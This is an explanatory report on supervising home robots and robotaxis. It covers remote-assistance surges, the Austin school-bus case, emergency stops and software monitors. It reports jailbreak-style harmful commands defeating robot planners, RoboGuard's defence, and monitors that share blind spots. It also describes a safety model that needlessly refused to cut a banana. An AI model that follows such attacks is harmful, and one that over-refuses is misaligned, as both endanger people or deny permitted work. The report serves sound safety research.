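Home robots of the same model run the same software, so one faulty update can give thousands of them the same problem at once. If an update made humanoids misjudge the dishwasher door, and 10,000 of them each needed five minutes of help that evening, the maker would face about 833 hours of work. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) warn in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* that something unsafe can also spread when robots share what they have learned, so a mistake learned in one kitchen could reach robots in many others without an update.

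A local power cut would turn off people's Wi-Fi routers while their robots kept running on batteries. The robots could not send requests for help until the power returned, and then they might all do so at once. A wheeled robot can simply stop when it loses its connection, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that a humanoid has to keep balancing, so the software that keeps it upright must run on the robot itself.

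Demand for help could surge even on an ordinary evening. Suppose 10,000 robots each do two hours of chores a day and need two minutes of help per hour. The maker would need 333 workers if everybody wanted the kitchen cleaned between six and eight, compared with an average of only 28 if the chores were spread over 24 hours. Having customers in other time zones would reduce the peak. So would letting the robot work while its owners sleep or are out, though then nobody at home could help it.

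A robot stalled in a kitchen does much less harm to the public than a car blocking a fire engine, and a family member can often free it. But remote help is harder in a home in other ways. The cars at dark junctions mostly needed the same answer, whereas a robot stuck in a cluttered hallway may need a worker to study that hallway and guide it out. The seller also can't retrieve a robot from a locked flat the way a company can tow a stalled car off a street.

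### Choosing which machine to help first

When there aren't enough workers, a better rule than answering in order of arrival is to divide the harm caused by each minute of waiting by the minutes needed to fix the problem, and help the machine with the highest result first. Answering in order of arrival is simple and seems fair, but it can leave a robot stranded on the stairs waiting behind fifty that only need to be told where to put towels.

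Suppose one robot causes 10 points of harm a minute and needs ten minutes of help, while another causes 3 points a minute and needs only one. Dividing harm per minute by minutes of help gives them scores of 1 and 3. Helping the second robot first results in 113 points of harm (3 + 110), compared with 133 (100 + 33) in the opposite order. The rule of helping the highest score first assumes that harm builds up steadily. If a robot is holding a pan over a toddler, the harm may happen all at once, so dangers to people should go to the front of the queue regardless of how long they take to resolve.

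Companies can also direct people to robots that haven't signaled for help. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) was an influential method for sharing a few people among many robots that learn from human corrections. It gives each robot a priority score, based on factors such as how uncertain it is or how likely it is to break a rule, and assigns the available people to the robots with the highest scores. In the HELP system, a model now predicts from moment to moment whether each robot needs a takeover. Its designers still kept a person on the floor who could request a takeover when the model did not predict the need for one.

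A priority score, like a robot's own request for help, misses any danger that the software doesn't recognise. Random checks would have only a modest chance of catching these dangers. If a company with 70 workers and 3,000 machines spent 5% of its staff time on one-minute checks, it could make 210 checks an hour and reach each machine about once every 14 hours on average. In a home, workers making these checks would also be looking through a robot's camera without being asked.

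Work can also be divided according to how much mental strain each person is under, as *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams* (2023) proposes and tests with pairs of people monitoring camera feeds. A sudden change in the number of machines can also make supervision harder. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated drones and had to name the colour of one that had vanished. Adding two or four drones from one clip to the next had no clear effect on accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it, and some participants said that large jumps made them panic.

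The task was artificial, since software would detect a missing drone. But a worker faces a similar jump in workload when covering for an absent colleague or when a quiet shift turns into a citywide failure. Handing over a few machines at a time should be easier, if the emergency allows it.

### Comparing the remedies

The same invented surge gives a rough idea of what each remedy achieves. Each row changes one thing from the example with 70 workers.

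| Change | Average wait | Machines waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 940 |
| Add 30 workers | 4.5 minutes | 450 |
| Affected machines ask half as often | 5.4 minutes | 380 |
| Help unaffected machines first | 17 minutes for affected machines, almost none for others | 630 |
| Switch off half the affected machines | 3 minutes | 210, plus 500 switched off |

Spare staff help with every kind of surge, including unforeseen ones, but companies must pay them even though they usually have little to do. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, wants regulators to ensure that companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. Trained staff from other departments could provide some of the extra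 help, but they would need regular practice and working connections to the machines.

Waymo chose to have its cars ask less often, which is cheaper than adding workers. In this example, halving the affected machines' requests helps about as much as adding 30 workers. But each check was there to catch a mistake, so a company should know how often workers said no before removing it. If they refused one crossing in 10,000, the checks were probably doing more harm than good by the time the city was gridlocked. But removing checks that had stopped one crossing in 50 would leave fewer cars stalled and allow more dangerous crossings.

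A company can sometimes have a person make one decision for many machines instead of a separate decision for each. A supervisor who knows that the power is out can tell every self-driving car in the area to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and an engineer can withdraw a faulty update from 10,000 dishwashing robots without checking each one by camera. These decisions have to be right, because a mistake will affect every machine at once.

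Helping unaffected machines first reduces the total number standing still by a third, but the affected ones wait longer. The longer wait is acceptable for vacuums but not for machines blocking fire engines. Switching machines off reduces demand most directly. Waymo did this by pausing its service, though only after cars had blocked emergency crews. A maker of home robots could act sooner and, whenever the queue grows too long, postpone chores likely to need help. Few families would mind if their laundry were folded a day late, but someone who relies on a robot to bring medicine would need an exception.

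All of these leave some machines waiting, so the machines must be able to wait without causing harm. On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars stalled again, in the traffic around San Francisco's fireworks. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that cars idling in the gridlock ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours. A humanoid that stands in a hallway until its battery dies may fall over, so while it still has power, it should put down whatever it is carrying and sit somewhere out of the way.

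This is probably the best remedy for home robots, because it works when the network is down and doesn't depend on the maker's forecast of how many workers it will need. It can't replace the others entirely, since a robot may get stuck where waiting is dangerous.

After the July gridlock, Mayor Lurie asked California for proof that driverless fleets can handle large incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Koopman had suggested in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that Waymo hold mock disaster drills with city officials. Makers of home robots could run a simpler drill in which several thousand docked robots send practice requests for help on the same evening, and measure how long the last one waits for an answer.

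## Answering, taking over and stopping a machine

Once a remote worker connects to a waiting machine, they can answer its question, take over its movements or stop it. Answering interferes least, because the machine still controls its own movements. But a wrong answer can undo a correct decision by the machine, as happened beside a school bus in Texas.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the arms were still out, but there was no crash.

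This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it would have obeyed the law if it had waited for the bus to leave, so in this case asking a person made the outcome worse. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them just before the worker replied, so the car did no worse than the traffic around it.

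The agency has not yet determined the cause. It published its account in March 2026 and has since added a similar incident from 25 March to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026) still listed the Austin case as open in late April. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

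A slow connection is an unlikely explanation. The car and the bus were both stationary and the arms stayed out, so a picture from a quarter of a second earlier would have shown the same scene.

### Why the car accepted bad advice

Three weeks after the incident, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American developers of self-driving vehicles how they use remote workers. All seven claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. Markey is a critic of the industry, and his office announced the findings together with plans for legislation on remote workers. But it also released the companies' letters in a single file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), the reply from a self-driving truck company.

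According to the letters, a Motional car will not follow a suggested path if it detects an object in the way, and a Waymo car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. These checks work when the vehicle can detect the danger. In Austin, the car's question was a factual one about a bus's signals, and a wrong answer to it does not create an obstacle that the sensors can detect.

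A better design would weigh the answer against the car's own evidence. Suppose the car was 90% sure that the signals were active, and that workers answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. (Both figures are invented.) After a "no", the chance that the signals are active is still

(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

or about one in three. A second worker's independent "no" would lower it to about 2%, though two people looking at the same poor picture may well make the same mistake. Waiting for that second answer costs very little when the alternative is driving past children.

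A home robot might stop before laying a tea towel on the hob and ask whether the hob is off. If someone says yes but the robot's sensor detects heat, the robot should keep hold of the towel and ask again. It should obey "stop" immediately but require more evidence before obeying "go", unless waiting is dangerous, for instance when it is holding a pan that has started to smoke.

### What the companies disclosed

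Some of the companies explained why they would not say how often their workers help. May Mobility replied that its rate changes too quickly to be informative and that companies count differently. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before a worker answers. Motional disclosed that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but without the total number of interactions, nobody can tell whether its cars ask for help less often. Makers of home robots could give the same excuses, so a buyer should ask for a clearly defined figure, such as minutes of remote help per hour of work.

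The workers' qualifications also differ by company. About half of Waymo's workers are in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. The other companies require a US licence, though Motional exempts a few workers whose physical disabilities prevent them from getting one. Markey's office considers Waymo's policy a safety risk. Waymo replies that it trains its overseas workers in local road rules, certifies them for each kind of request and leaves the most complex emergencies to staff in the United States. The worker who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain that mistake.

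Working conditions may matter as much as licences. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo measures its workers on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage hasty answers, although nobody has shown that it did so in Austin. No authority licenses people to guide home robots, so their makers will have to set their own tests and working hours.

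Most of the companies also reported their latency, or signal delay. The table gives the one-way figures from Markey's report, with a dash where the report has none.

| Company | Usual latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, workers in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, workers abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | – |
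| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has found an equivalent limit for remote assistance. When a stopped car sends a question, the worker takes much longer to think than the signal takes to travel. Waymo puts the average exchange at "a matter of seconds" and compares its latency to the blink of an eye. However, its latency figures are medians, so half the messages take longer, and it gave no worst case.

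### Taking over the movements

Delay matters much more in teleoperation, where a distant worker directly controls the machine's movements. Suppose a robot is moving at 1 metre per second, its picture takes 250 milliseconds to reach the worker, and the worker needs one second to react. By the time the worker presses stop, the robot has travelled

1 × (0.25 + 1.00) = 1.25 metres

If the command takes another 250 milliseconds to return, the distance grows to 1.5 metres before the robot starts to brake. One second is a reasonable reaction time for someone already watching, but anyone looking at another screen would need longer.

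| Situation, with the same delays | Distance covered before the stop command arrives |
|---|---|
| Robot moving at 1 m/s | 1.5 m |
| NEO at its listed walking speed, 1.4 m/s | 2.1 m |
| Toddler running at 2 m/s towards a robot moving at 1 m/s | 4.5 m |
| Car at 10 mph (4.5 m/s) | 6.7 m |

In many kitchens, a running toddler would reach the robot before a stop command did. The robot must therefore detect people and stop by itself, even while a human is controlling it.

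A remote worker may be more useful after an accident than in preventing one, as a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked by itself but still struck a nine-year-old, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB says a remote worker then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. A worker watching a home robot could likewise call an ambulance or alert the parents after an accident, even if they couldn't have prevented it remotely.

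Most of the seven companies do not let workers drive their vehicles remotely. Aurora argues that this also protects against hackers, since there is no remote steering or braking for them to seize. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its workers may take over only if the car is going 2 mph or less and its software grants access. The software then limits them to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

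A company that rules out teleoperation has to send someone when a machine gets stuck, which is harder in a locked flat than on a street. Home robots therefore need teleoperation more than driverless taxis do. Their makers could adopt Tesla's conditions, under which teleoperation starts only when the machine is at a standstill, its speed is capped and the connection is checked first.

For a good handover, the robot should also stop moving and show the worker where things are, what it is holding and who is nearby. If the worker uses hand controllers, the robot's arm should not jump to match the position of the worker's hand at takeover. It can instead copy only the hand's movements from then on. A clear signal, such as a coloured light, should show people in the room that a person is now in control.

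Handing control back to the robot is risky because its old plan may no longer fit the room. The worker may have moved a chair, or a child may have sat down in the cleared space, so the robot must check the room again before it continues. It should also discard old commands. May Mobility's system does not execute expired commands, and this rule is just as useful at home, where "move the pan left" may be safe when the worker sends it and unsafe three seconds later.

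### A cleaner with a remote technician

Tau Robotics rents out humanoid cleaners in San Francisco. Technicians in virtual-reality goggles supervise the AI remotely and take over when a robot gets stuck, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. The robots vacuum, wipe counters and take out the rubbish. The invitation-only pilot is open to 1,000 households at $30 an hour. The chief executive, Alexander Koch, says it is still mostly humans who tell the robot where to vacuum.

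Koch also says the technicians keep people and robots from getting too close. They can do this when someone wanders slowly into the room, but the toddler calculation shows why technicians can't be the only protection. If something goes wrong, a technician can put the robot into a "safety mode" that makes it lie down on the floor.

It is sensible for a robot that might fall to lie down, but it has to do so safely. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warns that humanoids are heavier than they look, can thrash about as they try to get up after a fall, and have grippers that can pinch. A robot could also hurt a crawling baby by lowering itself onto the child. The robot should therefore first stop moving its arms and feet, as far as balance allows. The technician can then check the floor and ask anyone nearby to move before making the robot lie down.

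Tau expects to phase out its technicians around 2028 or 2029. It has a strong financial reason to keep to that schedule, because the $30 an hour has to pay for both a technician's time and a robot that costs $50,000 to make. Before it removes the technicians, Tau should be able to show how often they prevented an injury and what the robot now does in the same situations.

### Stopping without a fall

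An emergency stop is a control that overrides a machine's other commands and halts it. It can cut the power immediately, or brake the machine under power and then switch it off. A control that leaves the power on after the machine has stopped does not count as an emergency stop under the usual rules for industrial machinery.

For a robot vacuum, cutting the power immediately works well. It is already on the floor, and its wheels stop within a few centimetres. A walking robot needs power to balance, so the same button could topple it. For a rough idea of the danger, consider a rigid pole of NEO's height, 1.68 metres, tilted 2 degrees from vertical. It takes about 1.5 seconds to fall, and its top hits the floor at

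√(3 × 9.81 × 1.68) ≈ 7.0 metres per second

or about 25 km/h. A robot with limp joints would crumple instead of falling like a pole, so its head might land more slowly, but whoever pressed the button would have no control over where.

A legged robot can fall when it loses power, so it is safer for it to sit or lie down before switching off. But this requires working software, and someone may be pressing the stop button because the software is faulty. A separate, simpler controller could lower the robot, but it would still depend on the motors and sensors. Makers can avoid much of this problem by giving the robot a wheeled base heavy enough to keep it upright without power. Such a robot can't climb stairs, but a family in a flat may not need it to.

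Grippers need separate thought because an emergency stop that locks every joint will keep a caught finger trapped, while one that lets every joint go limp may make the robot drop a kettle. Someone in the room must therefore be able to open the gripper by hand, without tools or an app.

A safe state is the condition a machine should enter when it fails or someone stops it. It varies between machines, and for some it is not "off".

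| Machine | Safe state | Danger if the power simply goes off |
|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Motors off, where it stands | Little, unless someone trips over it |
| Robot mower | Blades stopped and wheels braked | It may roll down a slope |
| Walking humanoid | Load put down, robot sitting or lying, then power off | It falls |
| Delivery robot | Parked at the edge of the pavement | It may block a dropped kerb |
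| Oven | Off | Little |
| Heating in winter | Kept above a minimum temperature | The pipes may freeze |
| Front door lock | Locked from outside, with a working key and inside handle | Someone may be trapped or shut out |

A buyer can't tell by looking at an emergency stop button whether it is reliable. Safety certification should establish that, and it is one of the issues in a lawsuit against Figure, which makes humanoid robots. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed the suit in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that the company dismissed several of his safety proposals in its hurry to reach the market, then fired him days after he raised concerns with executives. According to the law firm DDG, he had recommended keeping a certified emergency stop and had warned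 about ending safety certification work. He also alleges that the company removed a safety feature for the sake of appearance.

Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, also reports Gruendel's claims that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and will discredit his "falsehoods" in court. The allegations don't establish that any Figure robot has a faulty stop, but they give buyers a reason to ask for an independent test certificate, which would be useful whoever wins the case.

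### Who can reach the button

Factories put emergency stops where workers can reach them. A home robot moves around, and the person in danger may be a two-year-old who needs an adult to stop the robot. If the button is on the robot's back, the adult has to come within range of its arms to press it. An adult who is 3 metres away and walks at 1.5 metres per second takes two seconds to get there, and then has to find the button.

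A wireless button that hangs by the kitchen door or on someone's belt lets people stop the robot without approaching it. The robot should also stop when it loses the button's signal, because otherwise a flat battery would disable the button without anyone noticing. Voice control helps when someone's hands are full, but a screaming child or a running tap may drown out the command, and some people with speech impairments can't use it. A phone app should be the last resort because it is slow to reach.

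Each method fails in different circumstances, so a humanoid should have at least a stop button on its body, a wireless one and a spoken stop command. The spoken command should work for everyone in the house, including guests and children. The robot may occasionally stop doing the laundry because someone on television says "stop", but that is much less serious than ignoring a frightened visitor whose voice it does not recognise.

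Restarting a robot needs stricter rules than stopping it. Whoever restarts the robot should first check the room, and releasing the stop button should not set it moving again. If a child stops the robot because it is standing on the cat's tail, an adult at work should not be able to restart it from an app without seeing the cat.

### When the connection drops

The driverless-vehicle companies say that a vehicle that loses contact with its remote workers will keep itself safe, typically by pulling over. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can reach a safe place without the help it has just lost. The San Francisco power cut lends some support to this objection, since many cars stalled in the way of traffic. A home robot has less distance to travel to a safe place, but it may be on the stairs or holding a hot dish when it loses contact.

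The robot first needs to know that the connection has gone. One common method is for the remote station to send a short message at regular intervals, and for the robot to stop if several in a row fail to arrive. With a message every tenth of a second, the robot expects 36,000 an hour. If 1% go missing independently, stopping after two missed messages would cause

36,000 × 0.01² = 3.6 needless stops an hour

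while waiting for three would cause

36,000 × 0.01³ = 0.036 an hour

or about one every 28 hours. The extra tenth of a second costs only 10 centimetres of travel at 1 metre per second. Lost messages tend to come in bursts on a home Wi-Fi network, so the real number of needless stops would be higher, and the maker should measure it in ordinary homes.

Some machines can keep working when they lose their internet connection. A vacuum that finds its own way can finish the room. A robot whose safety depends on a technician watching it should put down its load and settle on the floor, because the technician can no longer supervise it. A robot between these cases might finish folding a towel but not start another chore.

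A household can also lose control of its devices even when its own internet connection is working. On 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services, which runs online services for many other companies, left Ring cameras and Alexa speakers unresponsive. Some owners of Eight Sleep's internet-connected beds reported that their beds were stuck at an uncomfortable temperature or in a raised position. Eight Sleep then added a way to control the bed from a phone over Bluetooth, without the cloud.

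A stop button in an app can fail for the same reason. Even when the phone and the robot are in the same kitchen, the command may travel to a distant data centre and back. Makers should send the command directly over the home network or Bluetooth, and keep at least one physical control that needs neither. People should also be able to operate heating, locks and ovens by hand during an outage.

### A test for a buyer or inspector

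A buyer can check much of this in an afternoon, with children and pets out of the house. They can try each available control to stop the robot while it walks at normal speed, carries a plastic jug of cold water and reaches into a cupboard. Someone who has never seen the robot before should also try the controls. Tape on the floor can be used to measure how far the robot travels after the command. The robot fails if it falls, drops the jug or moves again when someone releases the button.

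A few successful stops are weak evidence that a robot stops reliably. A robot that fails to stop one time in ten would still pass five tests in a row 59% of the time (0.9⁵), but 30 in a row only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Few buyers will have the patience to run 30 tests, so an inspector should run them and publish the results.

The second step is to disconnect the robot by switching off the Wi-Fi router in the middle of a chore. The robot should reach its safe state on its own, and the physical stop should still work. When the router comes back on, the robot should not suddenly carry out commands that piled up while it was offline. An inspector should also block the maker's servers while leaving the Wi-Fi on, because an app may handle one failure but not the other.

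The last step is to give the machine a wrong answer. The tester can leave an empty plastic cup in a box, ask the robot to turn the box upside down, and say the box is empty if the robot asks. For a home assistant, the tester can open a window that has a sensor, request heating and claim the window is shut. The machine passes if it points out the conflict and waits. A buyer can't make a remote worker lie, so the inspector should have the maker's staff send a wrong answer while a foam dummy lies in the robot's path. The inspector should then repeat the test with a question whose answer the robot's sensors can only partly check, as in Austin.

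## Using software to watch the machine

A robot that passes an inspector's tests will make thousands of plans that no inspector has seen, and some will go wrong too fast for a person to step in. Human reactions and network delays can use up the few seconds available, so the machine has to prevent the harm by itself. In those cases, people can contribute only before the robot starts and after it has finished.

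A language model can also be too slow for this. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on short generated videos of accidents about to happen, asking for the last moment at which a humanoid could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from those of human raters by 0.75 seconds on average, not counting the time the model takes to answer. A robot walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about a metre in 0.75 seconds.

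A model can safely spend several seconds checking a plan before the robot begins to carry it out. Simpler, faster safeguards can then deal with whatever happens once the robot is moving.

### Limits the planner cannot override

The planner, which is the AI model that chooses the robot's next actions, cannot exceed a speed cap built into the motor controllers. A fixed cap is the simplest kind, but a more flexible one depends on how far away the nearest person is. Suppose the sensor and brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, and the robot then loses 2 metres per second of speed every second. To stop within 1 metre, its speed v must satisfy

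0.1v + v²/4 ≤ 1

which allows about 1.8 metres per second. That is enough if the person stands still. A toddler running towards the robot at 2 metres per second uses up part of the distance while the robot brakes, so the condition becomes

0.1v + v²/4 + 2 × (0.1 + v/2) ≤ 1

and the limit falls to about 0.6. If the toddler could be within 20 centimetres, the robot should already be standing still. Software can repeat this calculation many times a second, and engineers can test it at every distance.

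An AI model can also stop the robot. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's latest planning model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. This works only if the model recognises the person and calls for the stop. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the company's robotics models where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A home robot with this feature therefore still needs a simpler brake that works without the model.

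*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, describes an evaluation in which a frontier model directly controlled the working end of a real robot's arm. The researchers stopped the real-robot tests after unsafe actions damaged hardware.

### Checking a plan against formal rules

Preventing a robot from handing a toddler a pill takes rules about objects, places and people, because the robot can do it slowly and gently without breaking a speed limit. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) describes an early runtime monitor for robots controlled by a language model. The monitor's rules are written in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. According to *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of such systems, the monitor checks each proposed action, blocks any that breaks a rule and prompts the planner to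 try again.

A household rule might be

always (holding a knife → not in the nursery)

where the arrow means "if this, then that". To check a plan, the monitor keeps track of three possible conditions: no knife in hand, knife in hand, and rule broken. Suppose the plan is to enter the kitchen, pick up a knife and go to the nursery. The first step changes nothing, the second moves the monitor to "knife in hand", and the third moves it to "rule broken", so the plan fails before the robot has taken a step. If the robot puts the knife in a drawer first, the plan passes.

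Rules about specific objects and rooms, such as knives and nurseries, cover only what somebody thought of in advance. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which starts from general rules instead. The designer gives it three: respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. As the robot moves, it builds a map of rooms, objects and people. A language model uses the map to turn the general rules into precise ones for that building, and a conventional program checks the robot's plan against them. If the plan fails the check, the robot follows the safety rules instead. This language model never sees the user's request, so a malicious user cannot manipulate it through the request.

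The researchers tested RoboGuard with seven kinds of harmful command, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone. They wrote ten versions of each and tried every version in three simulated settings, for a total of 210 trials per method of attack. The strongest attack on the unprotected planner produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3% while still letting the robot complete every safe task. Attackers who could see how RoboGuard worked and adapt to it succeeded 5.2% of the time.

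In a separate test, a real wheeled robot received 35 harmful commands. The attack succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it. Even if the 35 trials were independent, RoboGuard's true failure rate could be as high as about 8%. The trials were less varied than that estimate assumes, because the commands were five rewordings of each of seven ideas.

The researchers prove that the final plan always satisfies the precise rules, but not that those rules are the right ones. Some failures occurred because RoboGuard did not recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. The rules also depend on what is in the robot's map. When the real robot was ordered to collide with a person, RoboGuard at first allowed it to explore, because the map contained no people. It added a rule against the collision only after the robot had found the person. Similarly, no rule would protect a toddler hidden behind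 the sofa.

Outside checks are still necessary for models newer than GPT-4o, the 2024 model that RoboGuard's planner used. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that attacks on GPT-6-series models in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, succeeded in 72% to 94% of cases, and that the models refused none of them.

### A second model with written principles

A formal checker can only use rules that a person or a model has made precise. A second language model can instead use the plan and the scene to assess whether the action seems acceptable. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), working at Google DeepMind, gave such a model written principles to apply and produced the first ASIMOV benchmark for semantic safety.

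The researchers generated many of the principles by starting with ordinary photographs of homes or offices. For each photograph, one AI model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The first model then wrote safe and unsafe instructions for the new scene, along with a rule to prevent the danger. Other software merged overlapping rules and looked for situations where a rule would give the wrong answer, so that it could amend the rule.

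The researchers scored a set of rules by asking Gemini 1.5 Pro whether instructions broke them and comparing its answers with people's judgements. They repeated the test after telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying the rules.

| Principles | Length in characters | Agreement with people | Agreement when told to swap good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
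| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two general rules about a "good person" | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules generated from science fiction | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules generated from images | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline result, 84.3%, is the average of the last row. The ordinary score matters more for everyday use, and on that measure the model scored only four percentage points higher with the longest rules than with none. Some of that gain may come from the wording, since the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question. Detailed principles helped much more when someone had corrupted the model's values.

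This test used text and images, not robots. In a live demonstration over video, the model correctly allowed someone to cut a banana and rejected cutting a hand. On another occasion it rejected cutting the banana because its rules protected fragile items. A household that gets such refusals every day will look for a way to switch the model off.

Sermanet and colleagues propose putting the judge in a separate "safety brain" between the planner and the motors, but they did not build one. They did, however, test a second model on commands from seven successful attacks on self-driving systems. It classified five of the seven correctly with no principles or special prompting, and all seven with better prompting.

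### What newer tests found

ASIMOV-2.0, the benchmark that supplied the accident videos, also used written scenarios based on American hospital records. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the model has to identify the danger and predict whether alerting the grandmother would reduce it. The leading models of 2025 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written cases on average. The best model scored only 74% on predicting the effect of an action, which is closer to a monitor's task. Accuracy was lower on video than on text, by 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points for GPT-5.

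The models did worst at applying a robot's physical limits to a picture. They had to point to objects the robot could safely pick up if, for example, it could lift no more than 20 kg. Every model broke the stated limits in more than 30% of cases. The smaller, faster models that might run on a home robot generally scored lower across the benchmark. However, training on just 200 examples gave one Google robotics model the lowest violation rate, so makers could probably improve on these results with little extra training.

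Most newer figures come from makers. Hansen and Xu say Gemini Robotics ER 2 locates key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, to within 0.96 seconds on average. That isn't comparable with the 0.75 seconds for accidents because the task is different. Google DeepMind (2026) has also introduced a test of whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when uncertain.

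Other researchers have built benchmarks around household hazards. SafeAgentBench tests whether language-model agents plan tasks safely, and HomeSafeBench has models explore a home to look for dangers. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models understand and respond to risk, cites both. IS-Bench, which *LEASH* (2026) cites in its work on robot safety, covers interactive safety during daily chores. HomeSafeBench comes closest to testing what a monitor does, since a planner can handle a task safely and still miss a hazard outside that task.

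Finishing a chore is also poor evidence that a robot did it safely, so a maker that publishes only its robot's success rate leaves out how often the robot was unsafe. SafeVLA-Bench checks recordings of simulated robots against rules written in temporal logic. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that, in SafeVLA-Bench's results, models that completed over 90% of their tabletop tasks were still unsafe in 18% to 28% of attempts. In RoboCasa, a simulator of household kitchens, 38% to 56% of successful attempts broke at least one safety rule.

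### How few prototypes have independent safeguards

Heating is the easiest place to add a safeguard, because the hazards develop slowly and a fixed minimum temperature is simple to program. Yet Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) found very few safeguards when they reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning for *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*. Only four of the studies reached the pilot stage, and the reviewers considered none ready for industry to adopt.

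The review says that a model with more than an advisory role would need software that enforces limits, a hard-coded fallback controller and independent sensors to catch errors, "none of which appear in current prototypes". This is slightly too strong, because the same review later describes one system with a defined fallback and another that keeps the model's suggestions within the limits of a conventional controller. None of the four studies that let a model act by itself in low-risk roles included a formal safety analysis.

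Most of this research concerns offices and other large buildings, where a technician is often responsible for the equipment. A home may have nobody in that role, so a fallback is more important when a home assistant controls the heating.

### When both layers miss the same danger

Google DeepMind illustrates layered safety with slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice blocks a hazard that slips through a hole in another. The protection depends on the holes being in different places. Suppose the planner misses 5% of hazards and the monitor also misses 5%. If they fail independently, the share that gets past both is

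0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

But if the monitor also misses half of the hazards that the planner missed, the share is

0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025, or 2.5%

In a home with 100 hazards a year, that is the difference between one failure every four years and ten failures in the same period. The monitor's overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so a buyer can't tell from an advertised 95% detection rate which to expect.

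A less accurate monitor can even protect the home better. One that misses 20% of hazards, but independently of the planner, lets through

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%

which is less than half as many as the 95% monitor with the shared blind spots. To find out which it has, a maker should collect hazards that the planner missed and count how many the monitor catches. That takes a lot of testing, because 1,000 staged hazards would produce only about 50 misses to work with.

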